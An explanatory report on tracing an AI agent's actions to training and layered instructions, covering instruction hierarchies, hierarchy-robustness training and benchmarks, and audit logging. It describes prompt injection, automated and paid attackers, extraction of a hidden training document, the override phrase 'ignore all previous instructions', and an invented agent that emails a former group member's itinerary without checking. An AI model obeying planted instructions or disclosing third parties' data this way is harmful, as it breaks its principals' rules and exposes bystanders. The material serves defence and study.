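# Tracing an AI agent's action to the training and instructions behind it, and dividing responsibility for it

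## What shapes an AI agent's action, and who can see it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program that takes in and produces text, works toward a goal over many steps with little human supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) contrasts a chatbot, which names the best train from Paris to London, with an agent, which also books the ticket. Agents write software, answer customers, send email and spend money. When an agent does harm, people want to know why it acted that way and who should be held responsible.

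Both questions are hard because no single party writes everything that shapes an agent's action. Krook places the agent inside a "nested set of instructions" from two or more actors. A fuller list has five layers of influence: the model's training, a system message from the company that trained it, the configuration set by whoever built the agent, the user's request, and outside content the agent reads while it works.

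The model developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The deployer is whoever builds or configures an agent on top of the model, and the user is the person who gives the agent its task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, calls a deployer a "developer". Anthropic's term is "operator", meaning anyone who builds on its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

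### The agent loop

A language model cannot open a file or send an email itself. A separate, ordinary program called the harness does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first combines the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model generates either a reply to the user or a tool call, a short piece of text naming a program to run and the inputs to give it. If the model generates a tool call, the harness runs the program, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model generates a reply to the user, which ends it.

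Codex sends the entire history with every request, so a sentence in a file can affect an action long after the agent opened the file. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can handle at once, so as a conversation grows the harness compacts it, replacing the earlier items with a shorter list. In Codex, that list includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation and that the deployer cannot read. The text that led to an action may therefore be gone from the prompt by the time the agent acts. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), compaction has run in the background by default since October 30 in the Agents API, a service launched in September in which OpenAI runs the harness for the deployer.

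### A misdirected itinerary

Suppose a travel firm runs a customer service agent on a model from a large developer. The organizer of a walking holiday asks the agent for "the whole group's bookings". The agent searches the booking system for the group's code, finds nine itineraries and emails them all to the organizer. One belongs to a passenger who fell out with the organizer and left the group a month ago, but whose record still has the group's code. The organizer now knows that passenger's flight and where they will be staying.

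The case is invented, but its elements are common. The model developer had told the agent in a system message to protect personal data. The travel firm had told it in the firm's own prompt to resolve requests without involving staff. The organizer had asked for the whole group.

### The five layers

Training shapes an agent's behavior first and leaves the fewest readable instructions. The model developer adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that turn input text into output text, until the model tends to behave as the developer wants. Even if the travel firm's model has a reliable disposition to finish a task rather than stop and ask, nobody can open up the model and find a line containing that instruction.

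Developers publish their aims, OpenAI in the Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models but not some models built for specialized uses. Neither text records what training put into the weights. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges several ways a model can depart from it. Training may lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it, and the Spec cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

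Some training text can be recovered from a model. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training. The version Anthropic later released is over 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text), more than ten times the length of that model's published system prompt. A recitation like this is good evidence of what text the developer used in training, but it does not show which sentences, if any, affected a particular action.

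The weights stay fixed until the developer swaps in a new version, and a deployer can miss the swap. The model name "chat-latest" in OpenAI's API points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying subscribers currently get, and OpenAI changed that model on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A bug fix can also change behavior under the same model name. On September 25, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how two GPT-6 models handled pictures, and it advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations.

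The published aims also change. OpenAI revised the Spec on August 18, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and again on October 29, when it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the text around five values. The new version calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the order of authority among instructions "fundamentally unchanged". But OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects, which bears on agents, from the highest level of authority to one that users can explicitly override. An agent that went wrong in September was therefore operating under a different version of the published aims from one that went wrong in November,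 and since training can lag, its model may have matched neither version.

The vendor system message is text that the model developer places at the front of the prompt when a request arrives. Bolin explains that in Codex, only OpenAI's server controls this message, while the deployer's side supplies the tools and instructions that accompany it. The developer can rewrite the message at any time without retraining the model. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, found signs of one by asking GPT-5 for the current date through the API. It correctly answered August 15, 2025, which a model cannot know from its weights. When Willison added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had not displaced the hidden one. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its models, but other labs keep theirs private, according to the legal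 publication Lawfare, which also warns that such prompts can change rapidly.

The deployer's configuration includes the standing instructions, the list of tools, the permissions on each tool and the settings of the harness. The travel firm gave its agent an email tool that sends without anyone's approval, and that choice is part of the configuration, as is the sentence about not involving staff. In Codex, the configuration comes from instructions that OpenAI bundles with the program, a settings file on the user's machine, and a message about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission. That message covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

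Many of those outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting services to agents. A server that uses it can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, so a third company can alter what an agent is able to do while the agent is working. Since October 30, deployers who use the Agents API have also been able to replace the tool list of a running session, and changes to some kinds of tool apply from the next call to the model.

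The user's request, which looks like the simplest layer, is often more than one message. ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory feature can both add material that the user did not type that day. Since September 3, applications built on GPT-6 Astra have been able to send the model further instructions while it is still working on earlier ones. An agent can also schedule its own follow-ups through a feature that OpenAI added on October 23, so a run may begin when no user is present. Requests also leave things unspecified. For example, the organizer did not say whether someone who quit the group a month ago still counts as part of it.

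Outside content is whatever the agent reads on the job, including web pages, files, tool results and messages from other agents. By default, OpenAI gives this material no authority. But it still enters the prompt as text, and an outsider can plant instructions in it in the hope that the model will follow them. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Outside content can also cause harm without an attacker. The passenger's outdated group code was outside content because it reached the agent as a tool result, even though the firm's own staff had typed it in.

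Apart from training, every layer reaches the model as text in one prompt. Each message is labeled with a role, which may be system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The role determines how much weight the model should give the text when instructions conflict. It doesn't reliably show who wrote the text, so an investigator who relies on it to identify the author will sometimes blame the wrong person. Codex, for example, states the working directory and the type of command line in a user message that the user didn't write, and puts OpenAI's own wording about permissions in a developer message. OpenAI describes the user role as end users' input or a "catch-all" for other data, and lets deployers submit "assistant" messages that no model generated.

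### Who can see what

The grid below follows the definitions in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, with details of the hidden reasoning from Bolin's account of Codex. It describes OpenAI's arrangements, and other developers make their own.

| Material | Model developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Holds the weights and the training records | Reads what the developer publishes | Reads what the developer publishes |
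| Vendor system message | Writes it | May not know that it exists | May not know that it exists |
| Deployer's messages | Receives them with each request | Writes them | May not know that they exist |
| User's messages | Receives them with each request | Receives them | Writes them |
| Tool results | Receives them with each request | Usually receives them | Sees them in some cases |
| Hidden reasoning | Can decrypt it on its servers | May get a summary and an encrypted copy | May get a summary |

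The travel firm's engineers could not tell from their own prompt that another company's instruction about personal data sat above it. The organizer would see only a request and a reply with nine attachments. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is often the deployer as well, so the difference between the first two columns disappears.

Hidden reasoning is the record that an investigator would most like to read. Some models work through a problem in writing, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. OpenAI withholds the full text from deployers and users, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's own rules and partly for competitive reasons. Codex receives a summary and an encrypted copy, and sends the copy back with the next request so that the model can build on it. Some customers opt for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data.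 Bolin notes that OpenAI keeps only the decryption key for these customers. The only lasting copy of the reasoning is then the encrypted one on the customer's side, and neither the customer nor OpenAI can read it later without the other's help.

The model also has limited information. In an application built on the API, it cannot determine whether there is a user distinct from the deployer, or how its output relates to what such a user sees. It also rarely has full information about the user's situation or the safeguards around it, as OpenAI concedes in explaining why it writes specific policies instead of leaving everything to judgment. Nothing in the travel agent's prompt indicated whether a filter would check its outgoing email. That matters because telling an agent to leave the staff alone is fairly harmless with such a filter and rather reckless without one.

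### Record, cause and responsibility

"Why did the agent do that?" combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what the agent was told, which can be answered with a record of the exact text in the prompt when it acted and the sources of that text. The second is what caused the action. A record alone can't settle this, because it requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if some part of the text or the training had been different. The third is who should be held responsible for the outcome, which depends on duties, foresight and control as well as on causes.

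A small test by a software developer shows how a record of instructions can fail to explain a model's behavior. In a February 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, the developer described telling four models to act as if the date were February 6, 2026. Two of Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave that date. GPT-5 mini answered February 12, with the explanation that the developer's instruction conflicted with the system message and that it followed the system message. All four models had received the same instruction from the developer, so that instruction could not account for the difference.

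It is also unclear why the two OpenAI models behaved differently. GPT-5.2 may have received no second date, or it may have received one and used the developer's instead. Another participant posted what they said was the hidden message to GPT-5.2, a set of defaults on tone and length with no date in it. If that text is genuine and complete, it supports the first explanation, but a deployer cannot check whether it is. The thread gives only one answer per model, so the difference could also be partly due to chance. GPT-5 mini's explanation of its own behavior is plausible, but it is also generated text and would need testing like any other hypothesis.

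In the travel firm's case, a perfect record would contain the developer's sentence about personal data, the firm's sentence about staff, the organizer's request and all nine bookings, but it would not show which of them mattered. If the firm had left out its sentence about staff, the agent might have stopped to ask. Correcting the group code might have prevented the email even with every instruction unchanged. Both could be true, in which case it makes little sense to look for a single cause.

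Responsibility depends on more than the results of such tests. Krook compares the mixture of system prompt, user prompt, generated text, tools and other agents to the problem of "many hands" in business ethics, where a bad outcome has many contributors and no obvious culprit. If the sentence about staff did change what the agent did, it was still an ordinary thing for a business to write, and the firm could reasonably complain that the developer had trained the model to guess when it should have asked. If the sentence made no difference, the passenger would still have a grievance against the firm, which let an agent email personal documents without anyone checking the address.

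## Which instruction should prevail, and do models obey that order?

Model developers train their models to follow an order of priority, known as an instruction hierarchy, when instructions from different layers conflict. An investigator can use this order and the text in the prompt to work out which instructions an agent should have followed. The agent may not have followed them, however, as recent models have obeyed the hierarchy very unevenly in tests.

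### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its hierarchy the chain of command. The October 2025 Model Spec gives every instruction one of six levels, and the October 2026 revision left their order essentially unchanged.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What overrides them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | The Spec, the policies and OpenAI's system messages | Root rules |
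| Developer | The deployer's messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system instructions |
| User | The user's messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer instructions |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any instruction above, even an implied one |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, images | Not applicable: the model should ignore instructions here unless a higher level delegates authority |

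Root rules are mostly prohibitions. Even if a deployer tells the model that it is a library assistant and may print any book in full, the model should offer a summary instead of the whole text. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Guidelines can be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

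To decide which instructions to follow, the model should first gather every instruction in the Spec and every instruction in unquoted plain text in the system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model should then drop any instruction that is misaligned, superseded or probably a mistake.

An instruction is misaligned if it conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-priority one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer sets the model up as a math tutor that gives hints but never the full solution. When a ninth-grader tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints. In another example, the deployer of a recipe app has not prohibited other topics, but the model should still decline a request for sports news because the request goes against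 the app's purpose.

A later message supersedes an earlier instruction at the same level if it contradicts that instruction or makes it irrelevant. Users and deployers can therefore change their own instructions, but a user's later message does not supersede a deployer's earlier one.

Mistakes are harder to spot. A user may leave out a "not" or paste in text without reading it closely. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an odd request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The user did not put the article in quotation marks, so by rank alone the request would have the same authority as the user's own instructions. The model should point out the request and ask whether the user meant it.

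The model should follow whatever is left. Lower-level text should not change how it interprets a higher rule, however urgent or logical the argument. Authority can pass downward, though. If a user asks the model to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, that page gains authority it would otherwise lack. But if the page contains an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication, the model should stop and ask, since someone may have tampered with the page.

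Two careful people could apply this procedure to the same prompt and get different results, because judging purposes and spotting possible mistakes both take interpretation.

### The travel firm's three instructions

Three messages in the travel agent's prompt contain instructions. The model developer's sentence about personal data is at system level, the firm's sentence about staff is at developer level, and the organizer's request is at user level. The nine bookings arrived as a tool result and have no authority. Their lack of authority does little to help the passenger who left the group, because a hierarchy ranks only instructions and the outdated group code is a factual error.

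No level contains a later message that replaces an earlier one, and nothing suggests that the organizer mistyped, so the outcome depends on whether the request conflicts with the instruction to protect personal data. A strict reading of that instruction forbids sending one customer's itinerary to another, in which case the agent should have refused. But if the instruction is read by its likely purpose, a group's organizer may see the group's bookings, since a travel firm could hardly serve groups otherwise. The three instructions are then compatible and all apply, and an agent could follow the procedure faithfully and still send all nine itineraries.

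A different rule in the Spec fits the case better. OpenAI lists sending an email as a side effect, and says the model should prefer reversible steps and ask before a consequential action when it is unsure what the user wants. The agent could have replied with nine names and asked whether all of them were still traveling. This would have disclosed much less than the itineraries did and respected the firm's sentence, since the question would have gone to the organizer, not the staff.

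In October 2025 this rule was at root level, so neither the firm nor the organizer could weaken it. The October 2026 revision lets users explicitly override it, so a message such as "send everything now and don't check with me" would carry more weight. Nobody sent such a message in the travel case.

### Where Anthropic relies on judgment

Anthropic's constitution for Claude names three kinds of principals, the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, operators and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In these respects, the constitution resembles OpenAI's arrangement.

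But Anthropic adds that the order is not a strict hierarchy. Operators cannot remove certain protections from users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should refuse to help collect their data illegally. Claude should also trust an operator less if it gives clearly harmful instructions. Claude should refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, and should doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

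For most operator instructions, Claude has to use judgment. It should follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. The travel firm's sentence about staff easily meets this standard. The passenger who left the group gave no instruction, but Claude should still weigh that person's privacy against the organizer's convenience. OpenAI's models should also consider the likely preferences of third parties when they interpret instructions. Under the constitution, though, harm to a third party can be a reason not to follow even a clear instruction.

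The companies differ more plainly over conflicts between instructions at the same level. An OpenAI model should follow the later instruction. If an operator gives Claude one permissive instruction and one cautious one, Claude should lean toward the cautious one. The same two instructions in a deployer's prompt could therefore lead to different actions, even if each model follows its developer's rules.

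OpenAI defends ranking instructions partly as a limit on its own power. If it trained models to obey only the instructions that served its own view of the social good, it would be deciding moral questions across a very wide range of uses. It also argues that publishing how models should behave helps people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but argues that they fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. A ranking is more convenient for someone investigating an incident, because it often makes an action clearly right or wrong. When a model is told to use judgment instead, several actions may be defensible, so it is harder to show that the model departed from its instructions.

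### Training a model to follow the order

A published order of priority has no effect until a developer trains it into the model's weights. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and trained models on synthetic conflicts. If the system message says not to reveal the PIN 1234 and the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse. OpenAI later added the developer level between system and user.

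Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer method from OpenAI and define the order mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Each role in turn narrows the set of acceptable responses. If a role's instructions would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores the conflicting ones. Suppose the system message requires English, the deployer requires a bulleted list and the user asks for French. The first two instructions limit the set to bulleted lists in English, so the model ignores the request for French. This definition is narrower than the Model Spec's procedure because it covers only whether instructions are compatible and has no separate step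 for a probable mistake.

The training data consists of deliberately easy tasks. Each has a high-priority instruction (such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN), a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the response. A second language model without safety guardrails fills the blank. It tests a message on the model in training and revises it based on whether the attack worked, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training earns a reward when its response passes the check. Some tasks penalize needless refusal, such as those stating that a password is not confidential. Without them, a model could score well by refusing everything that mentions passwords.

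Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini. Average robustness, the share of responses that kept to the higher-priority instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. They also paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and on 11.7% against the retrained one. Adding a monitor that checked each response cut this to 7.1%. The improvement is large, but a persistent attacker can still get through. An automated attacker did better the longer the researchers trained it against the retrained model.

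Guo and colleagues included only tasks that a Python program could grade objectively, because a language model used as a grader can make errors that the model in training learns to exploit. This excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. It also excluded questions like the one the travel agent faced, since no short program can decide whether an organizer is entitled to a stranger's itinerary.

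Some of the benefit carried over to tasks outside the training set. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's own test of prompt injection against agents, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

Robustness rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in conflicts between system and user messages and from 0.83 to 0.95 in conflicts between developer and user messages, but it stayed at 0.86 in conflicts between system and developer messages. This last kind of conflict is between two companies' instructions, the model developer's hidden system message and the deployer's configuration. A deployer who does not know that the hidden message exists would have no reason to suspect such a conflict or test for it.

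### How often current models comply

Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's own model, while *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared models from many companies. The three researchers, who work at the security firm HiddenLayer, built 2,323 conflict scenarios and 365 controls without a conflict, and ran each one five times on 32 model configurations. Some configurations are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

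In one part of the test, the system prompt contains a rule and the user asks for something that would break it. In the other part, the user gives an ordinary task, such as summarizing email, and a tool result contains an instruction to do something else. Some of these scenarios give the model simulated tools for coding, retail or health support, and the effects of its actions persist from one step to the next.

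Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over the tool result in 69.6%. They averaged 96.6% and 98.3% on the controls, so most of the failures came from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
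| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

The newest models in the test were GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it included none of the models that lead the field in December 2026. The high scores are probably a fair guide to what a leading developer can achieve, but they are not evidence about any particular newer model. The low scores still matter because deployers keep using older and cheaper models after better ones appear.

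A model's score on one kind of conflict does not reliably predict its score on another. Grok 4.20 did well in conflicts with users and badly in conflicts with tool results. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in a tool result, yet complied with only 81.6% of the system prompts that restricted which tools it could use. Across all the models, a ban on one named tool was obeyed in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on calling any tool was obeyed in only 53.2%. A deployer who wants an agent to use no tools would therefore do better to remove them from the configuration than to rely on writing "do not use any tools".

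Wording made a large difference too. A detailed warning in the system prompt about instructions in tool results raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20's compliance rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%. Models also resisted planted instructions slightly more often when the user's innocent request described the desired result than when it named the tool to use.

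McCauley and colleagues point out that a tool result can have authority if someone higher up grants it. For instance, a deployer might tell the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The travel firm could have installed one that compared each itinerary with a current list of the group's members. A document that merely claims to contain an official decision gains no authority by appearing in a tool result.

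### Does the system prompt's rank do any work?

A model that follows its system prompt may do so for reasons unrelated to the prompt's rank. A model that tends to answer in JSON (a structured data format) anyway will appear to obey any system prompt that asks for JSON. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) designed a test that distinguishes following a prompt because of its rank from following it because of such a tendency.

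They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, and gave them to eight models that anyone can download and inspect. In the main condition one instruction was in the system prompt and its rival in the user's message. In a control, both were in the user's message. The researchers then subtracted:

effect of rank = rate of following the system instruction − rate of following the same instruction in the control.

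A positive number means moving an instruction to the system prompt made the model more likely to follow it. Every model had a success rate of at least 0.94 at following the instructions when nothing conflicted with them.

Three of the eight models respected the hierarchy: Google's Gemma-4-31B, with an effect of +0.45, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19). Two of Meta's Llama models (−0.29 and −0.26) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15) went against it, following an instruction less often when it came from the system prompt. Rank made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B. Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, and its software joins the system text to the user's message, which may well explain its result.

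The models that went against the hierarchy are now old. Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, and Qwen2.5-7B both date from 2024. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, which followed the system instruction in 4% to 18% of controlled conflicts. When the researchers put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, the same models followed the CEO's in 34% to 61% of cases. A claim of authority in plain words therefore seems to have influenced these models more than the official role label did.

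Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, predict which instruction it will follow. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last point before it generated its answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would follow the system prompt or the user with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of wording and which side had which instruction reached 0.80, so the activations contained information about the outcome that these features of the prompt did not. The activation-based classifier did nearly as well on Qwen2.5-7B (0.95) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93).

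A signal that predicts which instruction a model will follow does not necessarily cause the model to follow it. The researchers tested this by adding numbers to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to push it toward following the system prompt. On a set of four conflicts, one combination of four classifiers raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the two outcomes on those conflicts raised it only to 0.156. The combination of classifiers also had no effect in two of the eight arrangements they tried.

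This method is the closest thing investigators have to a way of telling which instruction a model is about to follow. But it requires access to the model's activations, which deployers of closed models do not have, and it was tested only on conflicts over format, wording and style. Nobody has shown that it works for a conflict between privacy and helpfulness.

### Automated judges often get the order backwards

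An agent in regular use may complete thousands of runs a day, too many for people to check. Another language model could judge whether each run respected the hierarchy. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges assess whether responses follow instructions, using 842 sets of instructions and rankings based on human annotation.

Fifty of these sets came from an earlier benchmark with many conflicts between system and user. On them, 14 of 16 judges ranked responses worse than chance, measured by rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and −1 is a complete reversal. GLM-4.6 scored −0.568 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored −0.474. Only GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash scored above zero, with 0.211 and 0.161, compared with 0.456 and 0.513 on the benchmark as a whole.

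In one example of this, the system prompt required three bullet points marked with asterisks, four sections and at least two words in capitals. The user asked for five bullet points marked with dashes, two sections and no capitals. Gemini-3-Flash correctly listed every conflict between the two, but preferred the response that followed the user, on the grounds that it matched the latest request. Under the hierarchy, it should have preferred the response that followed the system prompt.

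Fifty sets of instructions are a small sample, and these judges are not the newest models. Still, scores this far below zero are worse than random judgments would produce. An audit that relied on such a judge would tend to approve violations and flag correct behavior.

Judges are more reliable when asked a narrower question. When Wen and colleagues gave them a checklist of requirements to verify one by one, the stronger judges did about as well on tasks with system prompts as on other tasks. McCauley and colleagues gave their judge, GPT 5.6 Terra, a detailed rubric for each kind of test, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' verdicts on all 300 responses they checked. An auditor should therefore first work out which instruction ought to prevail in each kind of conflict, then ask the judge only whether the agent complied.

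### What the order can and cannot tell an investigator

An investigator who has the complete prompt, including the vendor system message, and knows which instruction should have prevailed can tell whether the agent departed from the hierarchy, but not why. The model may have treated text in a tool result as a command. Its training may have lagged behind the published order, since OpenAI usually writes that order to describe behavior up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. The departure may also have been random variation, since the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

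An agent that did what the hierarchy required did not necessarily do so because of the hierarchy. Gemma-3-27B, for example, followed some system prompts, but it would have followed the same instructions about as often if they had come from the user.

Researchers write pairs of instructions that no response can satisfy together, so they can tell from the response which one the model followed. Instructions in real prompts seldom conflict so clearly. The travel agent's email was consistent with all three instructions, if the one on personal data is read leniently, so the only way to find out which of them mattered would be to rerun the agent with parts of the prompt changed. Even perfect obedience would not settle who was to blame, because no instruction in the prompt mentioned the passenger who had left.

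In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI proposes one kind of record that would help. Before a complex task, the agent and the user should agree on its scope, and the system should store the agreement in a structured form that lists the tools the agent may use, a spending limit, a time limit and any other conditions. If the travel firm's agent had worked under a stored condition that each itinerary could go only to people on the current group list, an investigator could have seen at once that the ninth was not allowed. The record would show what the agent was allowed to do, but not why it did something else.

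## What must be recorded to trace an action?

To explain the travel agent's email, an investigator must reconstruct what was in the prompt when the model generated the call to the email tool, and what the harness did next. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case. A company's agent reads customer records, then drafts and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it should not have. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue that in most deployed systems, nobody could then establish with confidence what happened, whether it broke a rule, or who or what was responsible.

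### A minimum record of one step

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for logging what software does, is a useful starting point. It defines the fields to record for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identity and version. Both documents are still in development.

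The sample record below covers the step in which the travel agent sent its email, with invented values. The last column shows whether software that follows these conventions would log each field by default.

| Field | Entry for the email | Logged by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 7F3A, step 2, 12 November 2026, 09:41:07 | Yes |
| Model requested | large-latest | Yes |
| Model that answered | large-2026-10-07 | Yes |
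| Vendor system message | Not visible to the firm | No |
| Firm's system prompt | Template version 31, fingerprint 9c1e…, full text in separate storage | No |
| Approval of that version | Head of customer service, 3 November, "fewer handovers to staff" | No |
| Tools offered | Booking search, email | No |
| User's request | Organizer's account: "the whole group's bookings" | No |
| Outside content read | Nine booking records, each with its revision number | No |
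| Tool call | Email to the organizer's address, nine itineraries attached | Tool's name only |
| Human approval | None required by the configuration | No |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Errors only |

A log kept at the default settings would show that the agent used an email tool at 09:41 and that the tool reported no error. Without the recipient and attachments, nobody could tell this email from a routine confirmation.

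The record needs the specific model version as well as the general name, because a general name such as "large-latest" can point to different versions over time. It also needs the time of the call, so that an investigator can check the developer's published list of changes for bug fixes made without changing the model's name.

The firm cannot fill in the vendor system message, but it should write "not visible" rather than omit the field, so that an investigator knows to ask the developer. The developer may refuse, saying that the text is a trade secret. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a compromise for such cases, in which a company gives others a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details such as a version number and a fingerprint.

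A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a text. The same text always produces the same string, almost any edit produces a different one, and nobody can reconstruct a long text from its fingerprint. If the developer sent a fingerprint of the hidden message with every response, the travel firm would learn when the message changed. A court could later demand the text and check it against the fingerprint. The firm still could not find out in advance whether the message conflicted with its own prompt, so fingerprints would help more with investigation than with prevention.

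The record should include the user's request word for word. A summary such as "asked for group bookings" would hide the ambiguity about who still counted as part of the group, which is one of the things under investigation.

Each booking needs a revision number as well as a booking number. If a staff member corrected the outdated group code the day after the complaint, an investigator with only the booking number would open the corrected record and find no reason for the agent to have included the ninth passenger.

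Copying the full itineraries into the log would avoid that problem, but every engineer with access to the log could then read where nine people were staying. OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because of regulation, storage cost and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. For systems in regular use, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage and putting only a reference in the log. The firm's engineers could then investigate errors and delays without opening anyone's itinerary, and the firm could delete an itinerary without deleting the record of the step.

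Separate storage reduces the privacy problem but doesn't remove it. Fingerprints protect short pieces of data poorly, since anyone with a list of possible flight numbers can compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. Once the firm has deleted an itinerary, it can no longer show exactly what it disclosed. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy-protecting methods preserve enough detail for an audit. Ojewale and colleagues add that logs can be used to watch workers and users, and recommend recording who opens them.

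### Prompt versions and their approval

A version number for the firm's prompt identifies a template, which often differs from the text the model received. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how their harnesses assemble system prompts at run time. Pi combines a description of its role with the tool list, guidelines supplied by each tool, a project file, the date and the working folder. Adding a tool therefore changes the system prompt even if nobody edits the template. Aider has a separate set of prompts for each of 13 ways of editing files and selects a set based on the model in use, so replacing the model can also replace the instructions.

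The record should therefore contain the template version, the values that the harness filled in, and a fingerprint of the finished text. The template version alone would not show a change in the tool list. The fingerprint would change in that case, but it would also change every day if the prompt included the date, so an investigator could not tell from it alone whether a person had edited anything.

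The finished text has to be in storage too, since a fingerprint can only confirm a text that somebody already has. This looks expensive, because the harness sends the conversation history again with every request. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the prompts contain

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens,

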